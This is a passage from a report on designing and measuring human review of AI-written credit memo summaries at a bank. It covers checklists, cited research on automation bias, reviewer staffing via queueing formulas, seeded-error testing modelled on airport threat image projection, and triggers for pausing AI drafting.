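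Software can prepare much of this. The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* has a language model list the facts in a transcript, each with its page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. It also checks whether each citation is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it. In one example, a summary said a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited passage gave the amount but didn't mention life insurance, so the software marked the citation as insufficient. The same test could flag the word "recurring" in the packaging manufacturer's summary.

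The researchers haven't tested whether lawyers catch more errors with the prototype. A model also generates the list of facts, so the list could omit the same note as the summary. The reviewer therefore has to check the documents for anything the summary left out, even if the software reports no omissions.

### A checklist for the packaging manufacturer

Each question in this checklist asks for a fact and its location, so the reviewer can't answer it with a tick.

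| Question | Where to look | Answer for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Which company, period and currency do the accounts cover? | Cover page and column headings | The borrower, a full year, in dollars |
| What is EBITDA, built up from the line items? | Income statement | 2.1 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 2.2 = 6.0 million |
| What makes up other operating income, item by item, and which items will the company receive again next year? | Notes to the accounts | It includes 1.2 million from an insurer (page 88), which won't recur. |
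| Which one-off costs reduced profit, and what proves them? | Notes and invoices | The notes list none. Ask what the company spent after the fire. |
| How much interest and principal is due in a year, with the new loan included? | Every repayment schedule | 4.0 million |
| What is the DSCR on recurring earnings? | Worksheet | 4.8 ÷ 4.0 = 1.20, below the floor of 1.25 |
| Which covenants apply today? | Amendments, newest first, then the agreement | An amendment replaced the 2023 covenant. |
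| What limits the parent's guarantee? | The whole guarantee clause | It stops at 2 million. |
| How much does the largest customer buy? | Notes and customer contracts | 45 percent of output, which the summary leaves out |
| What else in the file could change the decision? | The whole file | The reviewer's own answer |

The third question exposes the insurance payment because the items have to add up to the total in the accounts. A reviewer who hasn't found the payment will be 1.2 million short. A question such as "Is EBITDA correct?" would be much weaker, because a reviewer could add up the line items, get 6.0 million and answer "yes".

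The checklist helps reviewers find only the kinds of errors its questions cover. Like the automated rule on other operating income, it would miss a one-off gain included in ordinary sales. The last question invites the reviewer to look further, but it is the easiest to answer with "nothing". The bank should add a question whenever reviewers using the list miss an error, and remove questions that never help them find one, since a list of 60 would encourage people to rush.

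### Four minutes a case in Los Angeles

The closest thing to a test of this kind of inspection comes from a court. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, ruling for the creditor on the papers alone. Court staff have to check those papers because nobody else will. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements.

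The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Trained law students assessed each case independently, taking about 14 minutes per case, and the majority view of three assessors counted as correct. In 4 percent of the cases, a major defect, such as the creditor suing too late, should have prevented judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount because the creditor had asked for too much. In 32 percent, the papers contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

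One part of the audit gives a rough catch rate for professionals doing their ordinary work. The researchers picked 92 requests at random. Six had a major defect, and the court rejected none of those six. This is a very small sample, and even staff who normally caught 39 percent of such defects would miss six in a row about one time in 20. But the result is still a warning to any bank that plans to give its reviewers a few minutes per file.

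Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, now an old model. It finds the relevant pages, copies the passages that bear on a requirement, and discards any it can't find in the original file. It then writes a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The user can click on a citation to open the page.

They tested it on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half saw the assistant's recommendations, while the others worked from the same checklist and documents without them. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent, and time per requirement fell by 25.9 percent, from about 49 seconds to 37. Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for one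 fact, such as the debt's balance when the original lender wrote it off. Errors on that requirement fell by 62 percent.

Accuracy isn't the same as a catch rate, though. Most cases met most requirements, so students could also become more accurate by raising fewer false alarms. The results by type of defect separate the two effects:

| What the defect required | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound cases accepted without AI | Sound cases accepted with AI |
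|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the request | 11 | 8 | 9 | 82% | 91% |
| Reducing the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 93% | 91% |
| Amending the papers | 44 | 38 | 39 | 69% | 82% |

For two of the three types, the assistant mainly reduced false alarms, and the students caught only one more defect with it. They clearly improved at catching the third type, excessive amounts, which they find by comparing two documents. That result is encouraging for a check of debt service against repayment schedules, though 18 cases are too few to rely on.

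Worledge and colleagues also looked for over-reliance, which they defined as accepting a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unassisted student had judged correctly. It occurred across the requirements, but in only a few cases for each. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

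The unassisted students also rejected more defective cases than the court had. They had more than twice as much time, and they had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist may have improved accuracy. The experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra time, but a checklist is so easy to add that a bank should use one anyway.

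Credit review differs from this task in several ways. The law fixes the court's requirements, and each has a yes-or-no answer, whereas nobody has written down every fact that could matter to a loan. The average court file is about 55 pages, less than half the length of some annual reports. The students used an AI to help check a creditor's papers, while a credit reviewer checks the AI's own text. The students also didn't have to decide whether earnings would recur. The time saved on finding a cited number may well carry over to credit review, but there is no reason to expect the same improvement in catching omissions. The trial also took a single session, so it can't show how people use the assistant after months of mostly correct advice. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

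### Citations or explanations

The trial doesn't show how much the citations contributed, because the comparison group had no AI help. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because free-form explanations had made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations in earlier studies. A model's explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. By contrast, passages that let users verify an answer reduced over-reliance in some experiments. For a credit memo, a citation to "page 64, line 12" is therefore more useful than a paragraph explaining the model's EBITDA figure of 6.0 million.

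The drawback of citations is that they direct attention to the pages the model used. The manufacturer's summary didn't cite page 88, so a reviewer who opened every citation would have marked them all "supported" and still had the wrong DSCR.

Highlighting inside the document has similar benefits and costs. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students three legal complaints to read and questions to answer about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the complaint, some saw both, and some neither.

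Students with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, compared with just over 22 for those with no AI, a saving of 30 percent. The summary alone saved no time, and students who had both seemed to be slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups.

The study by Nielsen and colleagues doesn't show that highlighting helps people catch errors, because it used only complaints for which two attorneys had rated the AI's summary ready to publish. An earlier experiment by Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, was closer to a review gate, because its participants had to check AI summaries of complaints. Nielsen and colleagues report that highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut the time per summary from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the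 summary saved no time. But only two reviewers took part, and the experiment had no numerical measure of quality. The reviewers said the highlighting made them trust the summaries more, which is a benefit only if the summaries are reliable.

Highlighting could lead a reviewer to skip an unmarked note. A parallel study by Nielsen and co-authors found no sign of this. Students divided their time between the sections of a document in the same way with or without highlighting. But those students had to answer questions about the whole complaint. A reviewer who only has to confirm a summary has less reason to read the unmarked parts, so the bank should switch highlighting off during the search for omissions.

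### Writing down a figure first

The worksheet in step 1 is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a question before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Depending on the forcing design, workers had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click to see it. Two plain designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also noted when the AI's confidence was low.

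| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain designs | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but workers still did much better with no AI. Across all questions, the forcing and plain designs performed about equally. A review gate exists to catch the AI's errors, so the result favours forcing. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that writing down an answer first works better than the other two. The effect may also be smaller among credit officers. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weak automation bias or none.

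Forcing also makes the work less pleasant. Workers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that chooses its review screen by reviewer preference may therefore choose the one that lets more errors through. The benefit of forcing was greater, on average, for people who enjoy mental effort.

Later tests with AI-written text have been less encouraging. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people use a language model to write answers based on a document. Some had to highlight passages, write their own answer or read the document before seeing the model's answer. These designs improved the text overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from invented content. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added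 the AI's to it, even when the two conflicted. When two figures conflict on a credit worksheet, the software should therefore make the reviewer choose one and cite the page that settles the difference.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra questions help people judge AI work. They asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not clearly fewer than those who had no extra questions. Doing both didn't help. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions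 group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. The evidence for general prompts to think critically is therefore weak. A question like "What makes up other operating income?" is different because its answer is on a particular page, but nobody has tested that kind of question.

Committing to a figure can also make people stubborn. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The AI improved their performance overall, but they were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first view, whether or not it was right. A reviewer who has misread a repayment schedule may likewise reject the model's correct figure. When the two figures differ, the reviewer should treat both as unconfirmed and return to the source.

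In the manufacturer's case, both figures would have been 6.0 million, and the match would have looked like independent confirmation. The worksheet helps only if it has a line for one-off income, with a page number, between reported and recurring EBITDA. Filling it in takes time, so it should cover only the few figures the decision depends on, not all 50 claims.

### Warnings, scores and motivation

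There is little evidence that displaying a confidence score helps, though it is easy to do. In the meal experiment, workers who saw a note about low confidence did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A high score could do harm by giving the reviewer a reason to skip a claim. General warnings are even easier to add, but professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed the AI just as often after seeing one. With a specific question at the top of the screen, such as the one about other operating income, the reviewer at least knows which page to open.

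A bank should test these choices on its own reviewers, using seeded errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a screen that works in a court may not work in a credit department.

Skilled people also have to be willing to do the job for years. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear role, insight into what the AI does well and badly, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. A bank could hold a monthly meeting at which reviewers compare the errors they found and propose changes to the checklist. It would take a few hours and give reviewers much better warnings than a disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes.

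### How many reviewers

Suppose a bank prepares 200 memos a month, with one summary each, and an inspection takes 45 minutes on average. The workload is

200 × 45 ÷ 60 = 150 hours a month

An average of 45 minutes per summary is realistic only if most summaries are in the light tier. For example, 200 summaries would take 150 hours if 20 got full inspections of three hours, 60 got standard ones of an hour and 120 got light ones of 15 minutes. A bank that makes mostly large loans would need far more time per summary.

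If each reviewer has 100 hours a month for inspections, one and a half reviewers could in theory do the work. But they would have no slack, and summaries don't arrive at even intervals. If the bank plans to fill only 75 percent of the available time, it needs

150 ÷ (100 × 0.75) = 2 reviewers

The reason for the slack comes from queueing theory. For a single reviewer who takes S minutes per inspection on average and is busy for a share ρ of the available time, the mean wait before an inspection starts is

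W = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

At 75 percent utilisation, this gives 45 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 135 minutes of review time. A reviewer with 100 review hours a month has about five a day, assuming 20 working days.

| Utilisation | Mean wait, in review time | In working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 0.15 |
| 75% | 135 minutes | 0.45 |
| 85% | 255 minutes | 0.85 |
| 90% | 405 minutes | 1.35 |
| 95% | 855 minutes | 2.85 |

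Going from 75 to 95 percent gives each reviewer about 27 percent more work but makes the wait more than six times as long. At 95 percent, the average summary would exceed the routing table's two-day limit before anyone opened it.

The formula assumes that each reviewer has a separate queue and takes summaries in order of arrival. It also assumes that summaries arrive randomly and independently, that inspection times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones), and that the system has run long enough for the average wait to stabilize. Inspection times in the mix of tiers above vary slightly more than that, which would raise the wait by about 10 percent. A bunch of memos arriving before a committee meeting would raise it further. Two reviewers who share one queue would have a mean wait of about 58 minutes at 75 percent and 417 at 95 percent, which is shorter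 because a summary never waits for one reviewer while the other is free. Sharing a queue works only if both reviewers have the authority and expertise for every tier.

The riskiest assumption is probably that reviewers inspect at the same speed however long the queue is. Reviewers with a backlog may hurry, and in *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The wait might then look acceptable while the inspections got worse. A bank should track time per inspection as well as queue length.

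The calculation also leaves out second inspections. If a quarter of the summaries need another 45-minute inspection because someone edited them or new accounts arrived, the workload rises to 187.5 hours. Two reviewers with separate queues would then be busy almost 94 percent of the time, and the mean wait would be 675 minutes. Adding a third reviewer would cut the mean wait to 75 minutes.

Better software might reduce the workload. If the bank achieved the full time saving from the Los Angeles trial, an inspection would take about 33 minutes and the original 200 inspections would take 111 hours. The bank would still need two reviewers, so it could use the time saved to search for omissions, where the evidence for human review is weakest.

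Two reviewers are also too few when one is on holiday. The other has 150 hours of work and 100 hours to do it in, so the queue grows until the colleague returns. There is also nobody to inspect the summaries that the remaining reviewer has edited. The bank needs at least one more trained person who can step in, even if they spend most months on other work.

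## Measuring what the gate lets through

Even with enough reviewers and a good checklist, some errors will pass the gate. A bank can estimate how many with a simple formula:

escaped errors = errors produced × (1 − automated catch rate) × (1 − human catch rate)

The human catch rate here is the share of errors reviewers find among those the software missed. It may be lower than their catch rate on errors in general.

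### An invented month

Suppose a bank prepares 200 memos a month, each with one AI summary of 60 claims, and 2 percent of the claims are wrong. The summaries then contain 200 × 60 × 0.02 = 240 errors a month.

| | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors produced | 240 | 240 |
| Left after automated checks that catch 70% | 72 | 72 |
| Left after human inspection | 29 | 50 |
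| Memos with at least one escaped error | 13% | 22% |

The last row assumes that errors occur independently. In the first column, the average memo has 28.8 ÷ 200 = 0.144 escaped errors, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.144), or 13 percent. If errors cluster, as Codex's did, the share of memos with at least one escaped error will be lower.

The second column is quite plausible, because errors that pass the automated checks are more likely to resemble the word "recurring" in the packaging manufacturer's summary than a wrong sum. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that AI-generated research will probably contain systematic errors of kinds that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. The paper doesn't measure this, but a bank that uses a catch rate from easy errors in the formula will get an answer that is too low.

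The formula also assumes that someone corrects every error the bank catches. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts recognised 44 percent of planted errors but revised only 21 percent of their own ratings on the affected items. In the invented month, the software flags 168 errors. If a tenth of them remain uncorrected because a redraft fails or a reviewer dismisses the flag, another 17 errors get through, for a total of about 46. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food assistance payments, uses separate rates for detection and correction for this reason, and a bank should too.

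Omissions need a separate estimate because a missing fact isn't one of the 60 claims. Material errors do too. If one in ten of the 29 escaped errors is material, about three material errors get through each month.

### Errors produced and the automated catch rate

Reviewers' corrections don't include the errors they missed, so the bank has to take a random sample of drafts before any checks and give experts plenty of time to inspect every claim in them.

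Suppose the experts find 24 wrong claims among the 1,200 in 20 drafts, a rate of 2 percent. If the claims were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.0 percent. (Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions.) But claims in one summary often go wrong together because they come from the same accounts and the same model run. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, does not treat its upper bound of about 2.1 percent as a limit on the real error rate, because its claims were grouped in cases.

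A standard correction divides the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of claims per summary and r is the correlation between errors in the same summary. With m = 60 and a modest r of 0.05, this gives 3.95, so the 1,200 claims tell the bank about as much as 300 independent ones would. The interval widens to between 0.9 and 4.3 percent, or roughly 110 to 510 errors a month.

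A bank that doesn't know r can resample whole summaries. It draws 20 summaries at random from its sample of 20, allowing repeats, calculates the error rate, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this method with 2,000 rounds, drawing whole scientific papers instead of single errors. With only 20 summaries, the interval will still be rough.

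The same drafts give a first estimate of the automated catch rate, which is the share of the 24 errors that the software flagged. To get more data, the bank can add simulated errors to a test copy of the system. *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* did this for cancer treatment because the clinics had recorded too few real errors. It put errors modelled on known high-risk failures into 5 percent of the test plans. A bank can run thousands of these tests overnight, because fatigue and awareness of being tested don't affect software.

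### What airports have learned from planted threats

Measuring human reviewers is harder. The most direct method is for the bank to add known errors, called seeded errors, to the reviewers' ordinary queue and remove them before release. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection (TIP). The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

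*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether TIP measures what it should. The study covered 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It also used the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

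TIP scores still overstated how well screeners detected real threats. Screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. A bank should expect the same bias from seeded errors. Reviewers who find 80 percent of the seeds may find a smaller share of the real errors, but a fall from 80 to 60 percent on similar seeds would be a meaningful warning.

Unrealistic test images are part of the problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot those flaws can score higher without getting better at finding weapons.

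It is less clear that planted threats make people more alert. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same amount of work in a laboratory search task. Either two people examined each image, or one person did and also saw many extra images that always contained a target. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people who saw the extra images found a larger share of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become readier to answer "yes" but not clearly better at telling targets from distractors. The extra images also raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent, far more than any bank would seed. Seeding a few percent of summaries is therefore best thought of as a way to measure what the gate lets through.

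TIP data have also shown fatigue among screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to drop after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster as the shift went on. A bank could likewise compare reviewers' catch rates on the first and last summaries of the day.

### Making a seed that reviewers won't recognise

Reviewing paperwork is more like a crime laboratory's work than like reading an X-ray image. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has sent its analysts fake cases since 2015. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as fakes. Some fakes were recognisable because the handwriting on the police forms was too neat. One examiner correctly identified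 a fake because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never handled it.

A seeded summary can have similar giveaways. If someone raises the manufacturer's EBITDA from 6.0 to 6.6 million but leaves the DSCR at 1.50, the reviewer can catch the error by dividing EBITDA by debt service. The DSCR must also change to 1.65, along with every sentence that depends on it. The bank should copy errors from its own records, run each seeded summary through the automated checks, and keep only those that pass. Otherwise, the test measures how well reviewers find errors that would not reach them in normal use.

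The most common mistake in testing a gate is planting errors that are too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which 100 errors planted in psychology papers turned out to be too simple for current models to miss. Making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In a credit memo, for example, that means removing the sentence about a customer who buys 45 percent of the borrower's output. A bank should grade its planted errors by difficulty and report a catch rate for each grade, because changing the mix could produce almost any overall rate.

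### Getting the seed out again

A seed that reaches a real memo would be an error of the bank's own making. The procedure has to fit the release rules of the gate:

1. A quality team outside lending and review creates the seed and registers it before it enters the queue.
2. The workflow service puts the seed in a copy of the summary and marks the copy's hash as one that the release service must always refuse.
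3. The reviewer inspects the copy and records a finding for each claim as usual.
4. Once the reviewer has recorded a decision on the whole summary, the screen reveals the seed.
5. The service restores the original. The reviewer inspects the restored text and everything that depends on it, then accepts or rejects the clean version.
6. Before the committee meets, software searches the memo for every registered seed.

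The fourth step differs from airport practice. Immediate feedback helps screeners learn, but a reviewer who is told "you found the test" halfway through a summary may assume the rest is sound and miss a real error further down.

The reviewer might also email the borrower about a figure the bank invented. Houston's quality staff notify any police officer whose name they use on a fake case, so the officer doesn't give it away. A bank could send all questions about a seeded summary to the quality team first.

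Alternatively, the bank can put a complete past file in the queue, with the borrower's name changed and no live loan attached. Nothing in the file can reach a real memo, and the bank can include some error-free files to measure the false-alarm rate as well. But each file requires a full inspection that helps no current borrower, and an experienced reviewer may recognise the company.

### Fairness to the reviewers

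Reviewers should know that the programme exists, what the results are for and who sees them, but not which summaries contain seeds. Announced tests are a poor substitute because, as *Blind testing in firearms* points out, people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Houston tells its analysts about the programme and gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a fake case and explains why. A wrong guess costs a dollar. The scheme shows the quality team what to fix, but it also made analysts extremely aware of the programme. A bank that copies it should accept guesses only after the reviewer has finished the inspection, so that hunting for tests doesn't replace checking claims.

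Seeds are much better for judging the process than for judging one person. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. Buser and colleagues found that telling screeners apart with a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 projected threats per screener while the test was challenging enough. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when the result has consequences for someone, took 214 on average. As scores rose over the four years, the number of threats needed grew because screeners near the top of the scale had similar scores.

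If a bank seeds 5 percent of its 200 monthly summaries, its two reviewers each see five seeds a month. At that pace, each reviewer would need more than three and a half years to see 214 seeds. The airport's figures may not apply to credit files, but five or ten results are too few to justify a warning or a smaller bonus.

In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends regularly planting anomalies, provided they don't harm the operators' performance or the people affected. For a bank, that means giving reviewers time in their schedule for the planted cases and never delaying a borrower's loan to run a test.

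### How precise 60 seeds are

Suppose reviewers find 48 of 60 seeded errors in six months, or 80 percent. With p for the share found, n for the number of seeds and z = 1.96, a common formula for the 95 percent interval is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

| Seeds found | Catch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58 to 92% |
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 68 to 88% |
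| 192 of 240 | 80% | 74 to 85% |

If 72 errors a month reach the reviewers, the middle row implies that between 9 and 23 get past them. This range accounts for chance variation, but not for seeded errors being easier to catch than real ones. It also assumes one seeded error per summary, because results for several in the same summary would not be independent.

Seeding more errors would narrow the interval sooner but could distort the result. If 7 of the 72 real errors are material, adding 10 material seeds already raises the number that reviewers see from 7 to 17. People are more likely to find things they see often, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found in breast screening, so extra seeds could make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate the measured catch rate.

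### Re-reviewing released memos

Seeds test for errors that the bank has thought of. To look for others, the bank should pick released memos at random each month and have a different reviewer inspect them against the borrower's file, without seeing the first reviewer's findings. The sample should cover every tier and include summaries that led to refusals. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate, which would be 20 memos a month here.

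Finding nothing is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share p of memos contains a material error, the chance of finding none in n random memos is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if reviewers find no material error in 300 memos, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 24 memos a year at this bank. The rule assumes that the second reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer would notice the error in only 60 percent of affected memos, the limit rises to about 1.7 percent. If the bank re-inspects 20 memos a month, it will take 15 months to reach 300, and it may well have changed its model by then.

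People will also come across errors by chance, for instance at a loan's annual renewal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a log of defects, and a bank could adopt the same practice. For each defect, the log would record the severity and whether someone found it during review, after review or after release. A rise in late discoveries deserves attention, but a low count may only mean that nobody looked for defects.

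### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two reviewers who independently inspect the same summaries can estimate the number of errors in the same way. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and both find c of the same ones, the estimated total is

N = a × b ÷ c

Suppose Okafor finds 24 errors in a batch of summaries, Weiss finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30 errors. Together they found 28 different errors, so about two remain. Okafor caught 16 of the 20 errors Weiss found, so her estimated catch rate is 80 percent.

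Suppose the batch also contains 12 one-off gains that neither reviewer recognises. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 42. Fourteen errors remain instead of two, and Okafor's real catch rate is 57 percent. The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder for both reviewers to catch, or when the reviewers talk and their lists become more alike as a result. Chen and Howe note that in visual search, when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

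Software engineers have used the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors, which few banks could spare. With two, a bank should read the estimate as "probably at least 30 errors". The bank can then test the suspected blind spot directly by seeding errors, for example ten one-off gains that the summary describes as recurring.

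### Time, edits, rejections and pages opened

Banks already record plenty about how reviewers work, and these indirect measures cost almost nothing to collect.

| Measure | What it can show | How it misleads | How a reviewer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per inspection | An inspection too short to be real | A slow reviewer may be confused or on the phone. | Leave the file open |
| Edit rate | Whether reviewers ever change anything | It falls when drafts improve and when reviewers stop looking. | Change harmless words |
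| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers use their authority | It depends on which borrowers and tiers they get. | Reject over trivial faults |
| Sources opened | Pages that nobody looked at | An open page isn't a page someone read. | Click through every page |

The edit rate is hard to interpret because it falls both when the model improves and when reviewers miss more errors. In the invented month, reviewers who catch 60 percent of 72 errors make 43 corrections. They would make about 22 if a better model halved the errors that reach them, or if the model stayed the same and their catch rate fell to 30 percent.

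The rate of agreement with the AI has the same weakness. The EDPS (2025) describes an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That could reflect either a good system or officers who never questioned it.

Sources opened is probably the most useful of the four, because it can rule out an inspection. If the log shows that a reviewer never opened the notes to the manufacturer's accounts, the reviewer almost certainly didn't inspect page 88, unless they had a paper copy. Time is useful mainly when it is short, since Beck and colleagues found almost no raw link between time and accuracy. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when errors become rare, and a steady decline in both sources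 opened and time would fit that pattern.

Asking reviewers how confident they feel adds little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they had run only generic checks. A bank should use all these measures to choose which inspections to re-examine. It should not set targets for them, because a reviewer can meet any target without finding an error.

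### When to tighten review or pause drafting

The bank should decide in advance which results will trigger action, because a manager with a full pipeline can explain away almost any single number. These triggers suit the invented bank:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find fewer than 5 of the month's 10 seeds. | Pause AI drafting until the bank knows why. |
| Reviewers find fewer than 42 of the last 60 seeds. | Move every summary up one inspection tier. |
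| Re-review finds a material error in one of the month's 20 memos. | Trace the cause and inspect other memos that could share it. |
| Re-review finds material errors in two or more of the 20. | Pause AI drafting. |
| The supplier changes the model. | Use the full tier until a new sample of drafts and a new set of seeds give acceptable results. |
| A seed appears in a memo. | Stop seeding and stop all releases. |

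Each threshold trades false alarms against delay. The monthly trigger fires when reviewers find fewer than 5 of 10 seeds, which will happen in about 0.6 percent of months if the true catch rate is 80 percent and in 85 percent of months if the rate falls to 30 percent. It would usually miss a fall to 60 percent, which the 60-seed trigger is there to catch. The 60-seed trigger has about a 2 percent chance of firing on a given set of seeds if the true rate is 80 percent, and about a 93 percent chance if the rate has dropped to 60. Recalculating it every month makes false alarms more likely over a year, but waiting for 60 new seeds takes six months.

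The re-review triggers also allow for chance. If 1 percent of memos contain a material error and the second inspection misses nothing, the sample will include at least one such memo in about 18 percent of months, or roughly twice a year. Pausing AI drafting each time would make it hard to use. The sample would include two or more in fewer than 2 percent of months.

During a pause, bankers write the affected sections themselves from the source documents, and summaries already in the queue wait. The EDPS checklist recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system over a suspected systemic problem without fear of reprisal. A reviewer who sees the same misread column heading in three files shouldn't have to wait for the monthly figures before stopping the system. Restarting should require a known cause, a fix and a fresh sample of drafts, and someone with no lending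 target should make the decision.

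## How review gates stop working

A bank can set sensible triggers for pausing AI drafting and then ignore them near the end of a busy quarter. The software will still require a name and an approval for every summary, so the gate will appear to work. Investigators have documented failures of this kind in other paperwork, some in great detail. Several other failures are plausible in credit departments but are inferred rather than drawn from reported cases.

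### Approval without reading

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. It usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement that it holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind on payments. Courts often decide these cases on the papers alone, so they rely heavily on the signer having checked them. In autumn 2010, allegations emerged that staff at large mortgage companies were signing thousands of affidavits without reading them, a practice known as robo-signing.

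The US housing department (HUD) insured many of these loans. For its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the HUD Office of Inspector General interviewed 22 people who signed documents at the bank. Several admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over an eight-hour day. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The inspectors also sampled 21 loans and found that nobody had verified the affidavit for any of them. The sample was small, and the bank's managers and lawyers sat in on some interviews, which may have limited what the signers said.

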